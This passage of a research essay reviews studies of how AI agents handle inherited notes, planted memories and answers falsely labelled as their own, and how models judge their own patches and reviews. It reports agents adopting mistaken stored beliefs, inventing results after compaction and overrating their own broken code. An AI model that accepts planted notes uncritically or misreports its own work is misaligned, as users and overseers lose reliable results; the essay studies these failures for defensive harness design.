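Naming the user as the source doesn't always prevent the error. In one example, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a method called Sentimental Archiving, which keeps everything. The agent correctly recorded this as the user's preference. When the user asked in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent applied the preference to the client, who had never expressed it, and told them to catalogue every item.

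Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this stage separately in *MemSyco-Bench* by supplying the memory themselves. They define memory-induced sycophancy as following a user's past belief or preference when the task calls for current evidence. Three of the benchmark's five tasks test whether agents can disregard a memory when the question is purely factual, when the memory applies to a different situation, and when verified evidence contradicts it. The other two test whether agents use a preference that is still valid and stop using one the user has replaced.

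In a preliminary test, Xiang and colleagues placed a mistaken user memory before a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent, and it gave the answer suggested by the memory 52.3 per cent of the time, up from 24.3 per cent. One example, about whether the Great Wall is visible from space, began "My school taught me", which makes it clear that someone is repeating what they learned at school. The model also needs to treat such a statement as a claim to check.

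Mao and colleagues tried several remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified worked best among those applied after the claim was in memory. Under Hermes-Agent, this cut failures in the same subject area from 36.3 to 27.8 per cent. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced them to 30.3 per cent, and having the user withdraw the claim in conversation reduced them to 33.6 per cent.

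This is fairly direct evidence that the way a harness presents saved notes changes how an agent uses them. But it concerns the notes' reliability, not whether the agent or someone else wrote them. A blanket warning could also make an agent doubt correct notes, which the failure rate doesn't measure. Given such a warning, the shop's agent would have to recheck both the missing database column and the owner's remark about the old app.

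### Authority under the developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both connect an instruction's authority to whoever gave it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. OpenAI has also published 596 test prompts based on clauses of the Model Spec, one of which tells the model to follow applicable "system, developer, and user instructions". That list doesn't include the model's own earlier messages, which have no authority by default.

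*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, describes Claude as weighing helpfulness across three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its API, and the end users. Claude is not one of its own principals, so a plan it saves for a later session doesn't become a principal's order just because Claude wrote it down, although the note may accurately report an order that a user gave.

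Both sets of rules give the same result for the shop's note. "My first idea was to change the API" doesn't oblige the resumed agent to do anything. "The user wants me to delete the backup" reports an instruction from someone with authority, so an agent that follows the rules and believes the note has a reason to obey. The rules can't correct the error, because an agent applying them relies on the note to identify the source.

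OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, and Anthropic's constitution lists limited knowledge of the context as one reason a model may behave unsafely. Both are relevant to an agent that inherits the note "The old app has no users". But the agent first has to recognize that the claim is an unsupported premise, which is harder when the note has left out "the owner thinks".

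### A note with separate records

The shop's agent could avoid all three errors by recording the source, the approval and the verification of each statement separately. Suppose that the owner dropped the suggestion to start with the API after the agent explained about the missing column. The note could then look like this:

| Statement | Source | Approval | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate the database before changing the API. | Agent's plan, turn 6 | Owner, turn 7: "Fine, database first." | A query in turn 5 found no address column. |
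| Change the API first. | Owner's suggestion, turn 4 | Replaced by the plan agreed in turn 7 | Not tried |
| Delete the backup after the migration. | Agent's proposal, turn 9 | No reply from the owner | The backup file exists (turn 8). |
| Nobody uses the old app. | Owner's remark, turn 11 | Not needed | Not checked; the server logs would show it. |
| The trial migration will pass. | Agent's expectation, turn 12 | Not needed | Process killed; no result |

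The resumed agent can follow the order of work, but it should ask before deleting the backup and check the server logs before dropping support for the old app. It also has to rerun the trial migration to guard against the invented results that can follow compaction.

The columns are separate because an entry in one doesn't determine the entries in the others. The agent verified that the backup exists, but that doesn't give it permission to delete the file. The owner has the right to choose the order of work but can be wrong about how many people use the app.

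The harness knows which messages came from the user and which from a tool, so it can fill in part of this table without relying on the model's judgement. The agent may still misjudge whether a reply counts as approval. Fixed columns might at least keep it from skipping that question, as a list of required facts prevented omissions in the migration test by Hunt and colleagues, though that test didn't cover sources or approvals.

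Turn numbers help only if the agent can still look up the conversation, as it can in Letta's searchable message store. If compaction permanently deletes the old messages, the note should quote the owner's exact words, as the first row does, so that the agent can judge in the next session whether the owner agreed.

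## A planted view presented as the model's own earlier answer

Recording who said what can help only if models treat the same statement differently depending on its source. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* by telling each model that an answer to a moral question was its own earlier answer, the user's or another AI's, and measuring how often the model came to prefer it. Nobody had actually given that answer, and Wang and Koch picked it because it was not the model's first choice.

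The experiment isolates the authorship label much better than a comparison of two harnesses could, because the answer, its position and its message role stay the same. It doesn't test a handoff, since the models had no unfinished work to resume.

### Planting an answer

The test used 78 dilemmas on subjects such as punishment, privacy and the allocation of scarce resources. In one, a hospital is short of beds during a pandemic, and the model must decide whether to give the first bed to a single young adult or to a middle-aged parent with three children. It answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent). Wang and Koch chose moral dilemmas because such questions have no correct answer, so a change of answer reflects a change in the model's priorities.

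Each trial had four steps:

1. They gave the model the dilemma alone and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the seven digits. The digit with the highest probability was its original first choice.
2. They picked a different digit to plant.
3. In a new request, they gave the model the same dilemma with one added line, such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3."
4. They recorded the probabilities again.

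Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities aren't available, so the researchers asked it each question 20 times and counted the answers. In step 3, the models had to give the digit first and then justify it in a sentence or two, so they chose before writing any reasons.

Wang and Koch count the model as committed to the planted position if that position ends up with more probability than the original first choice:

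$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{planted}) > P_{\text{after}}(\text{original first choice}).$$

Suppose a model's first choice in the hospital dilemma is 5 and the planted answer is 3. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

| | Digit 3 (planted) | Digit 4 | Digit 5 (first choice) | Other digits | Committed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| After, outcome A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Yes |
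| After, outcome B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | No |
| After, outcome C | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |

In outcome B, the planted answer has gained a lot of probability, but the model hasn't committed. In outcome C, the model has committed even though it now prefers 4. A commitment rate of 90 per cent therefore means that the planted answer overtook the first choice in 90 per cent of trials, not that the model gave the planted answer 90 per cent of the time.

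### The effect of the label

Wang and Koch varied the added line in two experiments. The first compared the memory line about "your previous answer" with an instruction ("Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully") and a suggestion that "some people" thought position 3 might be reasonable. The second changed only whose answer the memory line mentioned, replacing "your" with "the user's" or "another AI assistant's". The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model committed.

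| Model | Memory | Instruction | Suggestion | Self | User | Other AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 76 | 29 | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 55 | 36 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100 | 90 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 97 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 7 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 53 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42 | 73 | 28 | 41 | 13 | 14 |
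| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 54 | 6 | 19 | 12 | 7 |

The memory and self columns report the same sentence in two experiments, and they agree to within about a percentage point.

GPT-4o committed to the planted answer in 90 per cent of trials when it appeared as the model's own memory and in 29 per cent when it appeared as a suggestion. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since the suggestion's "may be reasonable" is a weaker claim than a report that someone gave the answer. The attribution experiment avoids this problem, and GPT-4o's rate still fell from 91 per cent when the answer was presented as its own to 44 per cent when it was presented as the user's and 17 per cent when it was presented as another AI's. None of the eight models followed the user's answer most often, which suggests that sycophancy alone doesn't explain the results.

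The effect was much weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch call newer (the last five in the table). With the memory framing, they committed in 12 to 42 per cent of trials. The gap between the "your" and "another AI assistant's" labels ranged from 5 percentage points (GPT-5.4) to 27 (Qwen-3.7-Max), compared with 31 to 74 in the older three. All five still committed 1.7 to 2.9 times as often to an answer labelled as their own, but they usually kept their first choice under either label.

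The division into older and newer models is loose. Phi-4 counts as newer here but appears with the older models in another part of the paper. Wang and Koch also acknowledge that they can't separate a model's age from its capability.

The groups may also have received different planted answers. According to the paper, Wang and Koch planted only digits to which the model had originally given a probability above 0.0001, but the trial counts suggest that they didn't apply this rule to every model. GPT-5.4 had 2,808 trials, which is exactly 78 dilemmas times six digits times six conditions, so they must have planted every digit except its first choice. GPT-4o had 870 trials on 62 dilemmas, or about 2.3 digits per dilemma. If the rule explains this difference, GPT-4o received only answers above the threshold, while GPT-5.4 also received answers to which it had originally given almost no probability.

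This can't explain the whole decline. DeepSeek-V3.2 received about 91 per cent of the possible planted answers and still committed in 80 per cent of trials with the self label, while Phi-4 received fewer than half and committed in 18 per cent. But it makes the size of the drop between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 hard to interpret. Comparing labels within one model is safer, because the same planted answers appeared under each label.

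Planted answers were also more persuasive when they were close to the model's own view. In five of the eight models, each extra scale point between the planted answer and the model's first choice reduced the odds of commitment by 18 to 49 per cent. An agent may therefore be more likely to accept a note that slightly misstates its earlier view than one that reverses it.

All five newer models responded more to the instruction than to the memory, with commitment rates of 53 to 97 per cent. Since the instruction arrived in a user message, they may have taken "Consider position 3" as a hint about which answer the user wanted. This suggests that changing "you planned to migrate the database first" to "migrate the database first" in a handoff note could affect a newer model more than changing who made the plan. That inference is tentative because the instruction's wording differs from the memory's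 in several ways.

### "Your" and "Note that"

The memory line contains the directive "Note that" and the word "your", either of which might make the planted answer seem important. To separate their effects, Wang and Koch tested the line with both phrases, with each one alone and with neither ("An earlier response to this question was: 3."). They used 20 of the dilemmas and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max.

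Across the four models together, removing "your" from the full line significantly lowered commitment, and adding it to the neutral line significantly raised it. Removing only "Note that" made no significant difference. Wang and Koch conclude that the possessive is responsible for the effect.

The results for individual models are less consistent. Qwen-3.7-Max fits the conclusion, committing in 35.8 per cent of trials with "your" alone and 10.0 per cent with neither phrase. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini committed at similar rates in every version. GPT-4o committed in 80.6 per cent of trials with both phrases, 24.2 per cent with "your" alone, 13.3 per cent with "Note that" alone and 10.8 per cent with neither. Wang and Koch take this to mean that GPT-4o needs both phrases.

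GPT-4o's figure of 80.6 per cent comes from only 31 trials, reused from the attribution experiment. Its other three figures each come from 120 trials, enough for all six possible planted digits on each of the 20 dilemmas. So some of GPT-4o's steep drop could come from less plausible planted answers rather than the missing words. The comparison between "your" alone and neither phrase doesn't have this problem, and in it adding "your" more than doubled GPT-4o's rate, from 10.8 to 24.2 per cent.

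The neutral line is also relevant because some harnesses don't state who wrote a summary. For GPT-4o and Qwen-3.7-Max, an unattributed answer had about as little influence as one attributed to another AI. With such models, Codex's "another language model" prefix might reduce uptake no more than omitting the author would. GPT-5.4-mini, however, committed in 23.3 per cent of trials with the neutral line but only 7.5 per cent when the answer was attributed to another AI.

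### After a counterargument

Wang and Koch then tested whether the commitments would last. They sent the dilemma again, repeated the planted answer and added an argument for the model's original choice. In the hospital example, the argument was that favouring the young adult overlooks the harm to three children who could lose a parent.

Among the trials in which the model had committed, the planted answer survived the counterargument in these proportions:

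| Model | Still favoured the planted answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 86% |

The attribution that had produced a commitment had no detectable effect on whether the commitment survived. For GPT-4o, about 24 per cent of commitments survived under each of the three attributions. Wang and Koch infer that models adopt a position through one process and keep it through a separate one.

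This design makes that inference hard to support. The counterargument came in a new request that didn't include the model's previous reply. The model was therefore answering the dilemma afresh, given the planted answer and an opposing argument, rather than defending an earlier choice that was still in its context.

The percentages also come from different sets of trials. GPT-4o committed to nearly every answer labelled as its own but to only 17 per cent of those labelled as another AI's, probably in cases where its first choice was weak. Equal survival rates in such different groups don't show that the label has stopped mattering. It is also unclear whether the label still varied at this stage, because the paper describes each request as repeating its original framing line, while the notes accompanying the prompts describe the stage as identical across conditions.

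For a harness designer, the share of all trials in which the model adopted the planted answer and then kept it is more useful. For GPT-4o, that share is about 22 per cent with "your" (24 per cent of 91 per cent) and about 4 per cent with "another AI assistant's" (24 per cent of 17 per cent). The label still had a large effect on the final result because it affected how often GPT-4o adopted the planted answer in the first place.

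### From a digit to a plan

Wang and Koch's models chose a digit in answer to one question, with no tools and no chance to reason in writing first. A resumed coding agent, like the online shop's, can query the database before it decides whether to migrate first, and it can reason at length before acting. Checking the database or reasoning at length could weaken the effect of a label, although an agent that doubts nothing in its notes won't do either.

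The fabricated answers were also single digits with no reasons given. A compaction summary usually explains at least part of a plan, and a model may judge that explanation on its merits, regardless of who wrote it. But a summary contains many claims, and the agent can't examine each as closely as it could a single digit.

The planted answer always conflicted with the model's own first choice, whereas a plan from an agent's earlier session will often be one the same model would choose again. Newer models may have resisted the planted answer partly because it didn't sound like them, so their low commitment rates don't show that they would ignore a real plan of their own.

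Results for moral questions may not apply to technical ones. In another experiment in the same paper, the models were more open to arguments for positions near their own, but this pattern mostly disappeared on 17 factual questions. Wang and Koch didn't repeat the attribution test on factual questions. Whether the shop's database has an address column is a factual question, while deciding when to rebuild the API may involve judgement.

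The test always used a second-person label ("your previous answer") and never a first-person note such as "I chose 3", so its result doesn't show how models would respond to notes written in the first person. An effect on which answer a model chooses also may not extend to how it evaluates work, since explicit authorship labels barely change the ratings models give finished work.

### A first answer that the model did give

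*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses factual questions and models' real earlier answers. The team, from Google DeepMind and University College London, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then gave the models a second chance to answer, along with advice presented as coming from another language model. This adviser was fictional, so the team could set its answer and its stated accuracy.

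In half the conditions, the model could see its first answer in its own earlier turn, and in the other half "xx" replaced that answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank, and the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its first answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer gave it no new information about the city. Other models also changed their answers less often when they could see them, by 24.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview (18.1 against 42.6 per cent), 16.7 for Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 for GPT-4o.

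To test whether the effect depended on authorship, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model changed a visible answer in 33.2 per cent of trials and a hidden one in 31.3 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

This result points in the same direction as Wang and Koch's, but the test used a different kind of question and an answer the model had actually given. The published prompt for this test changes only the second user message, so the answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn while the user's message attributed it to another model. If so, a few words of attribution cancelled the effect of the assistant role. The role can matter as well, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models placed up to 26 per cent more confidence in their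 own answers than in identical answers from a user.

However, besides changing the label, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer, and the warning alone might have made the model more likely to reconsider. Kumaran and colleagues report this test only for Gemma 3 12B, so we can't tell from it whether newer models are less affected, as they were in Wang and Koch's experiment. They published a later version of the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

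They also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the model might copy whatever answer it saw. To test this, they asked it which of two numbers was even and put the wrong answer in its earlier turn. The model changed that answer in 74.5 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent when the earlier turn contained its real, correct answer. The second was that text in the context might outweigh knowledge from training, so they invented cities and supplied all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still kept an answer more often when it was visible.

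The even-number test is encouraging for a resumed agent, because a model can usually reject a false statement presented as its own earlier answer if the truth is easy to see. The shop's agent would be in that position if it read in its notes that the address column didn't exist but already had a query result showing the column.

### When another answer contradicts it

Models don't always favour their own answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that contrary advice had far more influence than it should. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in an answer, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the first answer should fall to

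$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

so it should keep that answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have on average. In this example, a shift of that size would take its confidence down to about 0.37, and it would switch. Seeing its own answer gave Gemma some protection, reducing its switches after contrary advice from 85.0 to 39.2 per cent. GPT-4o had almost none, switching in 83.8 per cent of such trials with its answer visible and 87.9 per cent with it hidden.

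Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found a preference for the other side's answer in debates between copies of the same model. Each of five agents answered a question, saw its own answer and one peer's, and then answered again. The prompt labelled which answer was whose. Choi and colleagues took the cases where the two answers differed and measured how often the agent moved to its peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). They model the gap between the two as

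$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\lVert\alpha\rVert_1}.$$

Each *α* measures how strongly the agent already believed in that answer, each *w* is the extra weight an answer gets from its label, and the denominator is the agent's total belief after the update. Since the agents are copies of one model, the difference in belief should average to zero, and any remaining gap is then due to the labels.

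With labels, Qwen2.5-32B moved to the peer's answer 60.8 percentage points more often than it kept its own on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels, the gap shrank to 2.4 points. In most other combinations of model and test, the model also favoured the peer's answer, but Mistral-7B favoured its own on a set of school mathematics problems.

These results are compatible with Wang and Koch's. In their attribution test, the model saw only one supposed earlier answer, and calling it "your" answer made the model more likely to adopt it. In the debates, the agent's own answer competed with another one, and the agent may have taken the disagreement as a sign that it had made a mistake. The models in the debates were fairly small and came from 2024 or earlier, so the preference for peers' answers may be weaker in current models.

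If the shop's agent resumes and finds only its own note, the label "your" may encourage it to keep to the plan. If it also finds a file from a reviewing agent that recommends changing the API first, the same label could lead it to give up a sound plan because the objection comes from someone else. Removing both labels might help the agent compare the reasons, but this would be unsafe if the objection came from the shop's owner, who has the authority to change the plan.

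## The same work judged as the model's own or as someone else's

A label such as "your previous answer" can make a model more likely to adopt a position, but a resumed agent also has to judge whether the work it inherits is sound. If the online shop's agent left a bug in a half-written migration script, the next session could follow the plan exactly and still damage the customer records.

Several experiments present the same work to a model as its own or as someone else's and measure how well the model finds the faults. Most change where the work appears in the conversation, but Wang and Koch changed only the words describing it.

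### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. When the user's message also gives 3 as the answer, the model replies that the answer is 2. When Tsui instead prefills "The answer is 3" in the model's turn and lets it continue, the model ends its turn without correcting the error.

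A model that can correct the error in one place evidently has the knowledge to correct it in the other. Tsui calls the gap between the two the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers equally often from errors in its own turn and in the user's message, and 1 if it never recovers from those in its own turn. On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7 per cent of the errors in the user's message and 42.7 per cent of those in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57 per cent. Its average blind spot over three sets of problems was 41.4 per cent. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning averaged 64.5 per cent.

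The table shows how often these fourteen models reached the correct answer. The last column comes from a further test in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with a planted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
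| Mathematics solutions with a language model's real mistakes | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average, so the models could usually find the error when prompted to look. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models' training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets cut its blind spot by 76.0 per cent.

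Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning that they recovered more often from errors in their own turn. After such an error, Qwen3-14B reached the correct answer in 11.7 per cent of cases with reasoning turned off and 84.3 per cent with it turned on. The figure of 64.5 per cent is therefore weak evidence about a coding agent that runs on a reasoning model.

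The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to respond, since it must reply to an error from the user but can stop after an answer that appears to be its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. After compaction, a resumed agent starts a new turn, so it has to respond to its summary much as Tsui's models had to respond to the user.

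The errors were also planted. Tsui took real mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user message. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them, depending on the model and the test. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught in its own output, since it may have failed to correct the rest because it lacked the knowledge. The benefit is still much smaller than with the planted errors.

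### A wrong claim moved into a memory block

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used a set-up closer to an agent's memory. They put a false intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the agent's own reasoning and asked the agent to check its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a memory block inside a system message. They counted a correction only if the agent named and rejected the claim.

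Repeating the false claim outside the agent's reasoning raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and subject. Llama-3.3-70B corrected none of 30 mathematics errors when the claim was only in its reasoning, but 26 when a copy was in a memory block. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 16 of 30 to 28. The two reasoning models gained less, and only one of them improved significantly, which happened when the copy was in a memory block.

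Part of the gain comes from repeating the claim separately from the text around it. Chen, Su and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and found that neutral marks such as brackets accounted for some of the improvement, and the message role added more. A harness that copies one doubtful line from a long history into a memory block may therefore make that line easier to question, even if the agent regards the block as its own.

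The copies didn't improve the agents' final answers, because the agents often worked out the right number without mentioning the wrong one. Leaving an error unmentioned matters more when someone else will read the record. If the shop's agent uses the right number of customer records but leaves the wrong one in its progress file, the next session inherits the error.

By default, the models adopted a false claim from an outside source in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. A single instruction to trust the claim without checking it removed this resistance. Codex's advice to "avoid duplicating work" is a much milder instruction of the same kind.

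### A patch in the assistant's turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) gave models bug reports from SWE-bench and asked for patches (code changes meant to fix the bug). The models then rated how likely the patches were to be correct, and the researchers ran each project's own tests to see which ones worked. They chose bugs that an older model had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

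They presented each patch in three ways:

- in the baseline, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation;
- in the previous-turn condition, it appeared in the assistant's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating;
- in the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response.

To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Take one working patch and one broken patch at random, with ratings $r_{\text{works}}$ and $r_{\text{broken}}$. Then

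$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{works}} > r_{\text{broken}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{works}} = r_{\text{broken}}).$$

A model that rates patches at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always rates the working patch higher than the broken one gets 1. Raising every rating by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC, so a model can rate every patch too high and still score 1.

The baseline scored 0.99. For patches the model had written itself, the score fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. In 100 random pairs, the model would misjudge about one pair in the baseline, eight in the previous-turn condition and eleven in the same-turn condition, counting a tie as half an error. Ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

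The model rated its own patches accurately when they came in a user message, so the misconceptions that led it to write the bugs can't explain this drop. The assistant role alone doesn't explain it either, because when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the score stayed at 0.99 even with the patches in the assistant's turn. Across many pairs of models, the ratings rose mainly when the model rating the patch had also written it.

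The paper is slightly unclear about who did the rating. The caption to the main comparison indicates that GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 was the outside rater, but a later passage could mean that Claude Sonnet 4 did both ratings. The ambiguity doesn't affect the size of the drop.

How a model recognizes its own patch is unknown. It may do so because its own text is more predictable to it than another model's. But predictability alone can't explain the bias, since the model still wrote the patch when it appears in a user message. The bias seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the patch appears in the model's own turn.

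This seems to conflict with Tsui's result, in which planted errors caused trouble although the models hadn't written them. The tasks may explain the difference. Tsui's models had to start correcting without being asked, and most stopped too early. The models that rated patches were explicitly asked to judge the code, and that request may have worked rather like "Wait". But an explicit request isn't always enough, since the agents in *The Self-Correction Illusion* also received one and often failed to name the false claim.

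Reasoning also seems to help less here. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias in other reasoning models too. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce the bias, although they tested this on ratings of risk instead of correctness. Reasoning may make a model more willing to correct an obvious slip without helping it judge its own finished code fairly.

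### A review in a fresh session

If a model judges its own code better outside the conversation where it wrote it, it should find more errors in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, such as a date function that treated Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed the work in four ways.

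Precision is the share of reported problems that were among the planted errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The table gives averages over the individual pieces of work, so its F1 scores don't follow exactly from the other two columns.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
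|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second same-session review (p = 0.004, after adjusting for several comparisons), but not significantly better than a single same-session review (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage over both. In the revised version, Song excluded one of the three runs of the single review because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. With that run included, the advantage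 over a single review would have been significant.

The reviews were also in different languages, Korean in the original session and English in the fresh sessions, and the program that scored them compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors. This may have lowered the fresh sessions' scores, but the model may also review better in English, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

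Of the four reviewers, the one that saw only the request and the work is most like a resumed agent, which usually knows the task but has lost much of the history. It scored lower than the reviewer that saw only the work, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.057). Knowing the task may have made the reviewer more willing to accept the work, but the evidence for this is weak.

Even the best of the four reviews found only 1.4 of the five planted errors per piece on average, and it reported 3.1 other problems that didn't match any of them. Anthropic's separate evaluator also approved faulty work at first. Running the shop's migration script on a copy of the database would be a much better check than any of these reviews.

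### When only the words change

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote a patch changes its ratings. They kept the patch in the user's message and described it as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. A given model's average ratings under these descriptions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch was in the assistant's turn and the model had really written it. The models were rating how risky insecure patches were, so stated authorship could affect ratings of correctness somewhat differently.

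In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that labeling work as the model's own or someone else's consistently affected the ratings. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about characters, events, settings and style. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote no new text, they couldn't recognize their own work by its style.

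Chae and colleagues paired selections by the rater with selections by other models that the rater had scored almost equally without labels. They presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". The rater's own selections averaged 4.92 when labeled as its own and 4.50 when labeled as another model's. Selections by other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label.

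The real author made no difference in this test, but the pairing had already removed most of the difference in scores between the model's own selections and others'. The result does show that a false label had as much effect as a true one. When the models had earlier rated all the selections without labels, they appeared to prefer their own, but this preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues allowed for the selections' quality and excluded two models that gave almost everything the same scores.

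The two studies describe their label effects very differently, but the effects are similar in size. A difference of 0.42 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7 per cent of the scale's range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5 per cent. With 4,800 ratings, Chae and colleagues could detect a small effect reliably. Khullar and colleagues found a similar difference, but it was minor compared with the effect of position.

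### Why "your" has a large effect in some tests

These small effects are hard to reconcile with the test that used planted moral answers, in which GPT-4o was far more likely to adopt an answer labelled as its own than one labelled as another AI's.

Wang and Koch recorded whether one answer overtook another, while the other two studies recorded average ratings. A small shift in a rating can change a decision if the rating is close to a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent keeps any script it rates at 7 or above. A label that adds half a point changes the decision only for scripts rated between 6.5 and 7. If 10 of 100 scripts fall in that range, the label changes 10 decisions. This effect could explain a small gap like GPT-5.4's, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's.

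The age of the models explains more of the difference, since the label influenced newer models' choices much less. But all ten models in the story test still responded to the label. Age also can't explain why Khullar and colleagues found that position had a larger effect than wording, because they compared the two within the same models.

The amount of evidence in the work probably matters too. Unlike a planted digit, a patch contains the code that the model has to judge. Length alone is a poor explanation, because a short claim can be easy to check and a long document can be mostly opinion. In the Google DeepMind team's experiments, the label mattered for guesses about latitudes, but the model usually rejected plainly false answers. The story selections and the moral dilemmas had no correct answer.

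Labels may therefore matter most when the available evidence leaves the model uncertain. No experiment has varied the evidence and the label together, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, calling a plan "yours" would have little effect on whether the shop's agent believes the address column exists, because one query can check that. The label could have more effect on whether the agent keeps a design it finds neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

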